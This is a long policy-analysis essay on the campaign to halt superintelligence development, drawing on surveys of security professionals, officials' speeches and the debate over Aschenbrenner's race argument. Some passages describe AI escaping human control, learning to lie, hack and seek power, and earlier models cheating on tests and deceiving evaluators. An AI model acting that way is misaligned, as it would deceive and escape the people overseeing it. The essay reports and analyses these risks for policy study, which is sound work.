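IST invited 350 people to take its survey, some from its professional contacts and others suggested by respondents. Of these, 111 completed it between April 30 and July 15, 2026. The survey had more than 70 questions, some for specialists only.

Of the 111 respondents, 87% had served in the US government or still did, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47% had worked at the Pentagon, 36% at the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 21% in the intelligence agencies. The respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council, so IST reached much the same audience the campaigners want to persuade.

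The respondents were not typical of national security professionals, though. More than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people who worry about AI were probably more willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering questions about it. An officer who works on submarines or border security might answer differently. The respondents were also all based in the United States, so the survey doesn't measure opinion in Beijing, whose consent a halt would need.

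The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, funded the survey and was IST's partner in the project. Under IST's policy, the authors alone are responsible for the analysis. Two of the four work at the Forecasting Research Institute, a separate organization that helped refine the questions. Nothing in the report suggests that the funder influenced anyone's answers, but a campaign group has an interest in which questions a survey includes and which results get attention, so the full results are a better guide than the headlines.

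### How likely they think a loss of control is

IST asked for probabilities of three events, each over a different period.

| Event | Period | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Ten years | Median 33%; 87% of respondents said at least 10% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
| AI causes human extinction | 50 years | Most respondents said less than 1% |

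The first row is the survey's best evidence for the campaigners. If these answers are even roughly typical, many security professionals already take loss of control seriously, and campaigners would not have to start by convincing them it could happen.

But respondents disagreed widely. The middle half of their answers ran from 15% to 75%, with clusters towards both ends. Some of the publicity from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) obscured this. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), states that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability, not the share of respondents. According to Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Tkeshelashvili called respondents "very confident" at the launch event that it would happen, though half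 of them put the chance at 33% or less.

Respondents may also have had different events in mind. In their written comments, several described a gradual loss of oversight, in which officials hand more work to AI and lose the skills to check it, which is very different from a superintelligence seizing power. Three quarters of respondents put the chance of losing control at 15% or more, but only about a quarter put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more, even though the catastrophe question covered a longer period. Many must therefore expect that a loss of control would not cause mass deaths.

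This weakens the case for a halt. In the earlier example with invented payoffs, a 33% risk of losing control is enough to make both sides prefer a mutual stop, but only because losing control is assumed to be four times as bad as winning is good. An official who expects a milder disaster would accept a higher risk before giving up the race.

Even so, about 29 of the respondents put the chance of more than 10 million deaths at one in ten or higher, which would be an extraordinary danger by the standards of defense planning. If none of the other 239 people IST invited agreed, the share of all invitees would be about 8%. The true figure is probably between 8% and 26%, and it would be even lower among officials who have never worked on AI.

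The respondents' median estimate for AGI was 2032, and they expected superintelligence about five years later, although 20 thought AGI would never lead to it. A vocal minority rejected both terms, and several of them said companies used the terms to attract investment. Officials with that view would be hard to interest in a halt because they doubt the technology is coming at all.

Respondents to IST's survey were also split on whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, with 39% confident and 39% skeptical. None of the 42 who answered a separate set of cybersecurity questions was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had gone beyond its intended task in cyberspace, and nearly half thought it would depend entirely on how engineers had built the system. IST closed the survey days before the first of the AI security incidents of July 2026 became public,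 and Tkeshelashvili believes those incidents would have influenced the answers.

### How much risk they would accept

IST also asked how large a risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership. Hendrycks and colleagues feared that rivalry would push officials to tolerate far higher risks than Arthur Compton did before the first atomic test, and IST also had Compton in mind. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that the largest group of respondents, 35%, would accept a risk of less than 1%. Another 26% would accept 5% or more, including 12% who would accept at least 20%. About a quarter said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

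The survey's most widely quoted result compares these limits with respondents' own estimates of the risk. IST reports that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both questions, so the 61% is about 34 people, or less than a third of the sample. The press release omits this. The 61% also includes 16% who placed the risk in the same range as their limit. Only 45% placed it in a higher range, so the report is wrong to claim that most experts think the risk exceeds their limit.

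Even so, a person who thinks the risk exceeds the acceptable limit has a reason to want change, though IST did not ask these respondents what should change. They could want stricter testing, slower development or a halt. Answers elsewhere in the survey suggest that testing is the most popular of the three, since about three quarters of respondents considered model testing and evaluation effective at reducing catastrophic risk. Of the measures rated, international coordination came last, at 44%.

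That low rating is a problem for the campaigners, because a halt depends mainly on coordination between states. Respondents may think cooperation would help but doubt that governments will cooperate. They worried more about the lack of international norms for military AI than about any other diplomatic risk on IST's list, so many of them apparently want such rules but don't expect governments to agree to them.

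On the general choice between speed and safety, 38% of respondents wanted a balance, 32% leaned toward safety and 29% toward speed. IST describes this as slightly skewed toward caution, but the gap between safety and speed is three or four people, too few to show that the group leaned either way. Only 12% strongly prioritized safety, the position closest to a halt, and 2% strongly prioritized speed.

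### Which threats worry them most

When asked to name the three greatest threats that AI poses to US national security, 72% of respondents chose misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, and 51% chose automated disinformation. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems tied for third with security flaws in those systems, at 39% each.

Ceding agency covers only part of what the campaigners fear, since it describes people giving up decisions and not an AI taking control against their will. But the ranking shows that when security professionals consider dangers from AI, they usually think first of a human enemy. Dealing with hostile states and terrorists is their agencies' usual business, and the agencies have spies, budgets and legal powers for it. A warning about an AI that nobody controls doesn't fit those arrangements the way a warning about misuse does.

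The answers to the military questions were more mixed. The highest-ranked concern was that AI would speed up operations until human commanders could no longer keep up, which 62% put in their top three. Autonomous weapons that kill without human approval ranked second, and enemy AI eroding American technological superiority ranked third. So respondents worry about losing control on the battlefield as well as about falling behind. Keeping a person in charge of each weapon can address battlefield control, but it would do little to contain a superintelligence.

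Respondents also saw a great deal to gain from AI. Only 2% thought it offered the US military no significant opportunities. In the wider national security field, 78% named cybersecurity and defense, and 73% named intelligence analysis and early warning, among the functions that could benefit most. A halt would deny the armed forces the better systems that many of these people expect. Respondents also saw danger, with 54% expecting AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China and 7% expecting it to lower that risk. An official could take this as a reason to negotiate or to get ahead. In written answers, some respondents stressed winning the competition, while others would move resources into arms control even if it meant some loss of capability.

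### Support for arms control and support for a halt

Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10% opposed them, and 17% were uncertain. Most of the rest supported such agreements conditionally, often because they doubted that governments could design or enforce them.

Campaigners could easily misread support for an agreement on AI weapons as support for a halt. A halt would limit what anyone may build, while such an agreement covers only what armed forces do with AI. A country could train a superintelligence and still obey every red line that respondents endorsed. Among them, 96% said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said AI should not control nuclear command systems on its own. Smaller majorities would prohibit AI from starting military action that could escalate between states (70%) or from killing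 without human authorization (56%).

None of the 58 findings that IST published concerns a halt or a ban on superintelligence. The report mentions the Statement on Superintelligence as background to its discussion of red lines. The statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. No published result shows how many respondents agreed with the statement.

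The closest IST came was to ask whether developers should prioritize narrow or general-purpose AI systems, and whether they should prioritize low or high autonomy.

| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow purpose | 22% | 28% |
| General purpose | 28% | 10% |

Superintelligence as the companies imagine it would probably belong in the bottom right cell, which only one respondent in ten chose. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to steer development elsewhere, but people who would rather not prioritize a technology may still oppose banning it, especially if the ban binds the United States. MIRI's draft would also stop the development of more powerful general-purpose systems with little autonomy, a category that 28% of respondents favored.

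The survey more clearly supports the preparations that Barnett and Scher asked the security community to make. Respondents said that the US government has no process for deciding how to respond to a warning sign, and that it lacks the staff and tools to test AI systems independently of the companies that sell them. Several respondents also opposed a "Manhattan Project" model for AI because they thought it would make the government more dependent on a few firms.

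### What foreign policy experts expect

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank with a large membership of current and former officials, executives and scholars, ran a separate survey over almost the same period. It received 362 responses between April 30 and June 16, 2026, but only 237 people answered every section. CFR recruited respondents from its own members and from partner institutes abroad, according to Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*.

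These respondents had weaker ties to the security establishment than IST's. Of those who gave their details, 28% worked mainly in international relations or security studies, and 12% worked for a national government. As in IST's survey, most respondents were based in North America, and the results do not represent a wider population. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded CFR.

CFR did not ask about superintelligence or a halt in its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*. The closest question was how likely it is that a binding treaty on advanced AI, with checks like those of the international nuclear inspectorate, will exist by 2035. Such a treaty might regulate development without stopping it. The questionnaire mentions a lack of human control only in reference to autonomous weapons.

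The CFR survey is more useful on the last step of the campaigners' plan, an agreement between governments. More than 80% of respondents expected the international rules on AI to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035. IST's respondents also gave international coordination a low rating. When asked who would drive a binding agreement if one emerged, CFR's respondents most often chose a deal between the United States and China. MIRI's draft also begins with such a deal. In their shorter summary of the results, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal call a deal between the two countries "a dim prospect" in the present state of relations.

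More than 70% of respondents believed that a serious AI accident would make international rules more coherent, and only 9% expected it to make little difference. But more than 60% also expected an accident to concentrate advanced AI in fewer hands. Both could happen if governments agreed on common rules and restricted who may build the most powerful systems. Campaigners would get a halt only if the few remaining developers also stopped. Otherwise, a smaller number of projects would continue, perhaps under state control. A slight majority (53%) thought that a military crisis between the United States and China would make agreement harder.

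### What officials say in public

Anonymous answers can show what officials believe, but the campaign also needs some officials to speak publicly. The most prominent serving official to do so is Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. In his annual threat speech on October 16, 2025, McCallum said MI5 had to prepare for possible future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", according to the House of Lords Library.

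*MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025) is a speech mostly about terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. McCallum turned to AI after these, as the "one last risk", and began with how terrorists and hostile states already use it. McCallum then warned about autonomous systems, but added a disclaimer about Hollywood scenarios and expressed optimism about technology. McCallum said it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm, but proposed only that MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the government's AI Security Institute think hard about it.

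A year later the warning was more prominent. In the speech of October 13, 2026, McCallum described AI as a risk in itself, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). The greatest worry about misuse was that terrorists would develop biological weapons or create new pathogens. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. The new center shows that a security service can add AI to its established concerns. But such services normally assess threats, and doing so doesn't require deciding whether companies should stop.

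McCallum's 2025 speech had some of the political effect that campaigners hope for, though far short of a halt. It gave politicians a respectable source, and Lord Fairfax, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, quoted it in a question for debate in January 2026 that asked how the government would keep advanced AI safe and controllable. The House of Lords Library briefing for that debate mentions the campaign group ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligence and had the support of over 100 parliamentarians. It also notes that Britain still had no law specifically on AI, and that ministers had not said when they would introduce one.

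Other serving officials have kept closer to their agencies' usual concerns. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a warning from the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old equipment across critical infrastructure. The proposed remedy was better cyber defense. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which is close to the opposite of what the campaigners want officials to conclude.

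Retired officers are freer to disagree with such a policy. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, co-wrote the foreword to the IST report with Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive. They call the results "not comforting" and argue that AI companies face more uncertainty about loss of control than the companies have publicly admitted. They don't ask for the race to stop, but they want government and industry to build the capacity to test AI systems thoroughly instead of putting more resources into a race that everyone is already running.

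The survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, was similarly restrained in front of this audience. At the launch, which Mauro describes, the institute's Hamza Chaudhry suggested that policymakers give poorly funded defenders such as water and power utilities access to AI security tools, raise AI risks in detail with China, and look for action the president can take without waiting for Congress. An official could agree to all three without supporting the ban the institute campaigns for.

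## How a rival country replaces AI as the perceived threat

The survey by the Institute for Security and Technology found that security professionals tend to think first of a human enemy when they consider dangers from AI. Critics of the campaign for a halt fear that this tendency will distort its message, and that an official who hears that superintelligence endangers everyone will become more worried about China.

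The shift could happen in four steps:

1. An advocate tells an official that superintelligence threatens human survival.
2. The official asks whose survival is at stake and thinks of one country, because protecting that country is the official's job.
3. The official asks where the threat comes from. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so it has no army, no territory and no history of hostile acts. A rival state has all of these, and the official's agency already watches it.
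4. The official looks for a remedy. If the danger is a machine that nobody can control, the remedy is for nobody to build it. If the danger is a rival's machine, the remedy is to get there first.

This official has accepted most of what the advocate said: superintelligence may come soon, it would be enormously powerful, and the government should treat it as an emergency. But the official now sees a rival country, rather than the AI itself, as the source of the danger.

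### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

In securitization theory's terms, the official has turned a macrosecuritization into a national securitization. In a macrosecuritization, people accept that something larger than one state, here humanity, is in danger, and the fitting response is shared limits on what each state may do. In a national securitization, people want to protect the nation, usually against a rival state, and governments respond with armed strength, deterrence and attempts to gain superiority.

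In American writing about AI, the proposed remedy varies with the threat described. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tagged passages in their 25 texts by theme and counted how often two themes occurred together. The adversary theme overlapped with militarization 18 times and with regulation once, while the catastrophe theme overlapped with regulation 19 times and never with militarization.

These counts are small, and they partly reflect who was writing. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. Militarization made up about 11% of its tags and regulation 3%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization made up less than 2% and regulation 20%. A national security commission was likely to write about adversaries, but the campaigners want to take their case to this kind of institution.

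Scholars have suggested several reasons why threats are more easily framed around the nation than around humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Buzan and Wæver's view that nations and civilizations are more durable objects of protection than humanity because they have a clear "other" to define themselves against. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites research by Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon on mental biases that favor competitive strategies. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) argues that the routines of nuclear deterrence give states a stable sense of identity, which helps explain why states maintain those routines despite the risk of nuclear war.

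The shift can happen within a single speech. In the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall warns that no army could defeat a superintelligence that had escaped human control and no treaty could bind it, then concludes that America must mobilize completely. Mobilization need not mean a race, but it gives one country the task of dealing with a danger to everyone. Zweibelson goes further in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University's press. The article describes a war in 2030 in which American and Chinese AI systems set humanity back to the seventeenth century, yet Zweibelson still wants the "Free World" to win the race to AGI, as well as avert the dangers the winner would still face.

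### Sears's account of why great powers fail to act

The political scientist Nathan Sears made the fullest case that framing dangers as national security threats gets in the way of protecting humanity. In his 2023 dissertation, he examined why states so often fail to act on dangers that could destroy civilization. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the dissertation's summary.

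Sears argues that the outcome depends on the great powers, because there is no world government to declare an emergency on humanity's behalf or act on one. Within each power, some people describe the danger as a threat to humanity and others as a matter of national survival. The powers may be able to agree if the focus on humanity prevails, but if the focus on national survival prevails, they put their own strength ahead of the common danger because they fear "the Other" more than the threat itself.

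In Sears's theory, which description of the threat prevails depends on the stability of the balance of power, the influence and interests of each description's domestic advocates, and political leaders' beliefs about the threats they face. Sears tested the theory on the attempt to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. Campaigners can hope to change leaders' beliefs and perhaps which advocates leaders listen to, but they have almost no influence over the balance of power between the United States and China.

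The theory does not prove that framing causes failure. Sears says a macrosecuritization has failed when a credible speaker warns of a threat to humanity and states do not do enough to reduce it. By this definition, every failure leaves the danger in place, whatever its cause, so only the historical cases can show whether nationalist framing was to blame. Even in those cases, intense rivalry might have produced both the nationalist language and the lack of cooperation. If so, changing the language would have little other effect.

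Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) explain the same record differently in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, which examines the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992. They argue that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, or treat them as permanent. A leader who thinks this way could agree that superintelligence endangers humanity and still not see it as an emergency.

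### Accepting the danger and choosing to race

Leopold Aschenbrenner's book-length essay series *Situational Awareness*, released in June 2024, is the best-known example of the reasoning that worries the critics. He had spent the previous year at OpenAI, on a team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people.

He takes the technical problem seriously. In the chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*, he explains that developers steer their models by having people rate answers and reinforcing the good ones. That method will fail when models produce work that nobody can judge, such as a million lines of code in a programming language the model has invented. A system that learns by trial and error to make money may also learn to lie, hack and seek power, because those strategies work. Unless researchers find a better method, he sees no particular reason to expect superintelligent systems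 to keep obeying humans, and he thinks they might eventually conspire to push people aside.

MIRI's researchers could agree with most of that, but Aschenbrenner, unlike them, believes alignment is solvable. He expects researchers to use a mixture of methods to align systems somewhat smarter than people. For example, AI assistants would help people check other models' work, and researchers would look inside models for signs of lying. Millions of copies of these trusted systems would then work out how to align far more capable ones. He calls this muddling through, and admits that it is in some sense a terrible plan. He is frightened by how fast AI could advance, because AI that improves AI might go from roughly human ability to vastly superior ability in less than a year.

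Jan Leike, who had co-led the same OpenAI team, later gave this optimism some support in *Alignment is not solved*. He writes that alignment increasingly looks solvable, though early models trained heavily by trial and error cheated on tests and deceived their evaluators.

Aschenbrenner's central argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* is that if alignment is solvable but takes time, the leader in a race needs time to spare. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months at the most dangerous moment and still be 18 months ahead, but the same pause would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind. He therefore sees a large American lead as a condition for safety and a close race as the most dangerous situation.

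Aschenbrenner also thinks China could catch up. When he wrote, it had learned to make adequate AI chips, it had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and it could steal American research from poorly guarded companies. He thinks that if the Chinese Communist Party won, robotic police and perfectly loyal AI systems could protect its rule from coups and revolts forever. He says misaligned superintelligence is probably not the biggest risk from AI, and he worries more about new weapons, destructive wars and permanent dictatorship.

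His argument against a treaty directly challenges the campaign for a halt. A government that understands superintelligence well enough to fear it, he writes, also understands that falling a few months behind could be permanent. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s held because each side kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating, whereas a country that cheated on a superintelligence ban might gain everything. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly winning. The offer would promise noninterference and a share of the benefits in exchange for safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

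In his closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner calls his position "AGI realism", which holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that it must not mishandle the job. He includes calls for an indefinite pause among proposals that are "clearly not the way".

Much of this argument works if the United States can gain a long lead and is willing to use it for safety, but both conditions are doubtful. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Aschenbrenner could answer that better security would widen the gap, but he also observes that no company has shown much willingness to make significant sacrifices for safety. The deal he proposes also depends on China not attacking while it loses the race, though he expects the temptation to strike first to be tremendous.

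### The critique and the replies

Futerman, who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, responded the following month with *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024). He applied Sears's theory and concluded that *Situational Awareness* was a clear case of national securitization. He counted 31 mentions of national security and six of humanity. Of the seven uses of the word "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to AI's danger to humanity. Word counts are a crude measure of an argument, but they show which threat a hurried reader would remember.

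Futerman's more serious charge is that the essays help create the race Aschenbrenner claims to predict. Aschenbrenner expects AGI to require vast spending and the mobilization of American industry. Futerman replies that a government would pay for this only if someone convinced it that national survival was at stake. Without such persuasion, AGI might take much longer to arrive, and states would lose less by pausing, since they would be giving up an expensive and dangerous project they had not yet committed to.

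Futerman also finds Aschenbrenner's case against a pause circular, because Aschenbrenner says the United States cannot pause since it must beat China, yet his belief that it must beat China rests partly on ruling out a pause. Futerman also doubts that a lead over China would ever serve its purpose, because a security establishment that equates AI supremacy with survival would find reasons to keep going once it was ahead, as the Manhattan Project did after Germany's bomb program had failed.

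Some readers thought Futerman had given too much weight to stories and too little to incentives. One pointed out that Aschenbrenner does consider a treaty, but rejects it because either side could gain by breaking it, regardless of how the race is framed. Futerman conceded that he had missed the passage, but thought Aschenbrenner had not justified this claim. States that put their own survival first might prefer a stable agreement to a race that could provoke a war. This disagreement is about the payoffs and risks of racing, so it can't be resolved with securitization theory.

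Another reader agreed that Aschenbrenner was wrong to call his conclusion inevitable, but thought he was probably right about what to do. A third had become more sympathetic to him because there seemed to be no better option if neither a pause nor a macrosecuritization was likely. This reader thought that Republicans were likely to win the 2024 election, that some of them dismissed AI safety as a left-wing cause, and that they might listen only to national security officials.

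Futerman answered that pessimism about one approach does not make its opposite the best fallback. Technical standards, safety tests and legal duties for developers don't require anyone to declare an emergency, and a national race could eliminate them. The reader, who favored the outreach, clarified that they were suggesting talks with security officials, not a Manhattan Project for AI, but added that the talks would more or less inevitably lead to such a project. For anyone who expects this, the proposal makes sense only if a government project would be better than what companies would do without one.

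### The valley of doom

In 2025 Futerman returned to the question of how much campaigners should want governments to understand. He described three ways a country might slow AI down, each with different supporters.

The first is general public worry. People who fear for their jobs, their children's safety or their privacy could form a coalition and push politicians to restrain AI companies, much as public opposition slowed nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The resulting rules might cover only the products companies sell, leaving them free to develop stronger systems in private. This approach also depends on the idea of a race for survival staying weak, since governments often override domestic concerns in the name of security.

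Fear of extinction could also slow development if an alarming incident or a persuasive demonstration convinced political leaders that AI itself might kill everyone. An incident would do this only if people blamed the AI rather than terrorists, China or careless engineers. Otherwise, those who want faster development would argue that only a good actor with powerful AI can stop a bad one.

The last route is to persuade officials, on national security grounds, that a superintelligence in anyone's hands, including their own government's, endangers the country. *The Manhattan Trap* and MAIM, the proposal for mutual sabotage, both try to do this.

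Futerman imagines a graph with the US government's "awakeness" to AGI along the bottom and safety up the side. At low awakeness the risk is moderate, because public worry can still slow AI and fear of extinction may produce some useful policies. As officials grasp that superintelligence could decide the balance of power, they commit to winning, and public worry and fear of extinction lose this influence. Safety falls into what he calls the valley of doom, where only national security reasoning can slow AI. If officials then come to understand the whole danger, safety rises to its highest point.

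He calls the national security route fragile because it requires officials to make many judgments that favor restraint. They might decide that China would never risk a war over AI, that an American data center under a mountain would be safe from attack, or that China has a hidden project nobody could sabotage. They might also doubt that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. Any of these conclusions could turn the argument for restraint back into an argument for racing. People who fear extinction have a more direct reason to slow down.

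The curve is a conjecture that Futerman drew to clarify his thinking, and he did not fit it to data. He admits that "awakeness" is a confused idea. The term combines knowing that superintelligence is possible, prioritizing it, expecting it to bring a decisive advantage, and seeing it as an existential threat. An official could have any of these attitudes without the others.

The earlier example with invented payoffs shows when a valley would appear. Losing control has a payoff of -100, and holding back has a payoff of 0 if the rival also holds back. The table uses a range of values for winning and for the risk of losing control.

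| What officials believe | Value of winning | Risk of losing control | Expected payoff from racing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is neither very powerful nor very dangerous | 5 | 10% | −5.5 |
| AI is powerful but controllable | 50 | 10% | +35 |
| AI is dangerous but brings little advantage | 5 | 40% | −37 |
| AI is both powerful and dangerous | 50 | 40% | −10 |

Racing is worthwhile only in the second row, where officials know about AI's power but not its dangers. Officials who learn about the power first pass through that row and may start a race before they learn about the dangers, but those who learn about the dangers first never enter it. In this example, the valley results from the order in which officials learn these things, and a campaigner has some control over that order.

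The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed American security professionals, and many already took loss of control seriously. But most did not expect it to be nearly as deadly as the example assumes, so many may still belong in the second row.

Futerman concludes that whether to alert the government depends on how likely campaigners are to convince it that AI itself is the threat, and on whether a less alert government would keep the world safe enough. Someone who thinks that companies left to themselves will probably cause a catastrophe has little to lose by trying. He also holds that a security agency can support a framing based on the danger to all humanity. He thinks these agencies have been receptive to warnings of extinction so far, but they might become less so once they were committed to beating China.

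### Whether people can redefine the threat

If persuasion helps turn an issue into a threat, as securitization theory holds, campaigners may also be able to use it to change what people feel threatened by. Futerman recommends separating the general technology competition with China, which he expects to continue, from a race to superintelligence, which both countries could avoid. He thinks that without this distinction, officials will treat any proposal to slow down as surrender in the wider competition.

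Other critics of Aschenbrenner accept that governments will treat AI as a security matter but want them to be more precise about which part of it is dangerous. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, much of the American reaction focused on the company's nationality. The critics would have preferred more attention to the fact that anyone could download the model. That concern would have applied to American companies too, and might have led to a norm against releasing the most capable systems openly.

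Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that even national securitization can lead towards macrosecuritization. A state that fears AI-designed biological weapons may require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which also protects other countries. If it makes companies guard their models against Chinese spies, those safeguards also keep the models from terrorists. And it is easier to get one government to act than to start with an international agreement. In their view, the effect of a security campaign depends less on whom it claims to protect than on how it describes the threat and which measures follow.

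This is the best answer to the claim that any appeal to national security must backfire. But a state can adopt both measures without giving up its lead, and the second helps it stay ahead. A halt would require the state to give up the technology it hopes to lead with. The argument therefore supports the modest preparations that Barnett and Scher asked for better than it supports a halt.

Framing can also only partly change how officials see a threat. China has a large army, a capable AI industry and real disputes with the United States, and no campaign will persuade American officials otherwise. Campaigners would have to convince them that the danger superintelligence poses to both countries is more urgent than the rivalry between them, which would continue.

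### How talk of a race weakens regulation

Security officials also hear about AI from AI companies and their investors, not only from campaigners. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, observes that the leading companies used to speak of benefiting all humanity, but that over about two years they and their investors came to describe AI as a contest with China. Werner thinks the change served them because it could bring public money and contracts, and help them get the regulation they wanted and avoid the rest. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for American leadership in a 2024 newspaper article that also called for massive investment in infrastructure from which OpenAI could benefit.

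Aschenbrenner had a financial stake as well. Lawfare reported that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. This is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not show that he is insincere. Werner finds in the early writings of Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest. AI also became much more capable during those two years, which would have made governments more interested in it whatever the companies said.

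The effect on policy is easier to trace than the motive. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state laws on AI might undermine national security. Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to test powerful systems.

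A warning about AI's dangers can also be used to argue against a pause. Abiri quotes Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he described extraordinarily grave threats to national security within two or three years, then argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. Senator Ted Cruz similarly said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not burden developers with European-style regulation. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, supporters said the United States would lose to China without it.

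Congress did not pass the ban, so race rhetoric does not always succeed. Abiri shows that companies and politicians rely on it, but not that regulation would have been stricter without it. Many of them would have opposed new rules on economic grounds anyway. Still, race rhetoric has an advantage over complaints about costs because it turns a policy choice into a test of patriotism. A halt would be more vulnerable to it than any rule Abiri discusses, since it would stop development altogether.

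Chinese leaders hear this language too. Werner warns that if they believe the American claim that the loser of the race will be permanently subordinate, they have strong reasons to speed up, steal models or disrupt the supply of advanced chips. Doing so would seem to confirm the American warnings. Abiri finds similar language in China, where Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In 2023 the government dropped a planned licensing requirement for generative AI services, while keeping its controls on content. Abiri links the dropped requirement to the race but acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial, because Beijing makes such decisions in private.

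## How threat warnings can lead to secret government AI projects

An official who comes to see a rival's AI as the threat must still choose how to respond. Many critics of the campaign for a halt expect governments to build powerful AI themselves, probably for the armed forces and probably in secret.

### The military-research argument

*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), an essay first published in Palladium Magazine, uses "doomers" to mean people who fear that AI will cause human extinction. Landau-Taylor argues that if they convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, the government will drive AI research for military purposes instead of regulating it to a halt. He says the government has done this with every powerful new technology for a hundred years. The work would move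 from companies to military laboratories, along with many of the same researchers.

Landau-Taylor's main evidence is what happened when the campaigners warned technology investors. Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute that became MIRI, met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events and was the company's first investor. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013, including the head of MIRI, whether their warnings might speed up the research they opposed, and says both thought it plausible.

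This record shows that warnings about AI's power can attract people who want to build it. But an investor who believes such a warning can profit only by backing a developer, while a government can also license, tax or ban the technology. The entrepreneurs' response is therefore weak evidence of what legislators would do.

Landau-Taylor names no technologies in support of the hundred-year pattern, but several fit it. The US government developed the atomic bomb, long-range missiles, spy satellites and satellite navigation for military or intelligence use, and the Defense Department funded the network that grew into the internet. Quantum computing may follow the same pattern. In its *2025 Report to Congress*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. The commission presumed that China was racing to build a quantum computer that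 could break codes and was probably hiding its most advanced work. It warned that whoever got there first might gain an irreversible advantage. Advocates of an AI race reason the same way about superintelligence.

Still, the government does not always respond this way. Biologists learned to splice genes in the 1970s, and some of them feared creating new diseases. The main response came from a civilian health agency, which funded the research and wrote safety rules for it. The United States has also given up some military technologies. In 1969, President Nixon ended its offensive biological weapons program. After seeding clouds over Southeast Asia to flood enemy supply routes, the United States agreed to a 1977 treaty against using the weather as a weapon.

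Biological weapons and cloud seeding are weak precedents for a halt, because the armed forces developed both before giving them up. A state that built a superintelligence it could not control might never get the chance to give it up. American leaders also thought they could manage without biological weapons and cloud seeding, and few of them think that about AI. Gene splicing is a more hopeful precedent, but nobody had told the government that the first country to master it would dominate the world.

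Landau-Taylor, who doubts that AGI is coming soon, also argues that delay would do no good, because American institutions are becoming less competent and would handle superintelligence worse in ten years than now. But a government that incompetent might slow AI down if it took over development, whereas Landau-Taylor expects the campaign to accelerate it. Delay might also help if dangerous AI does lesser damage before it can threaten everyone, as one reader expected in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. Slower development would then leave more time to notice the warning signs and correct mistakes.

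### What became of the proposals

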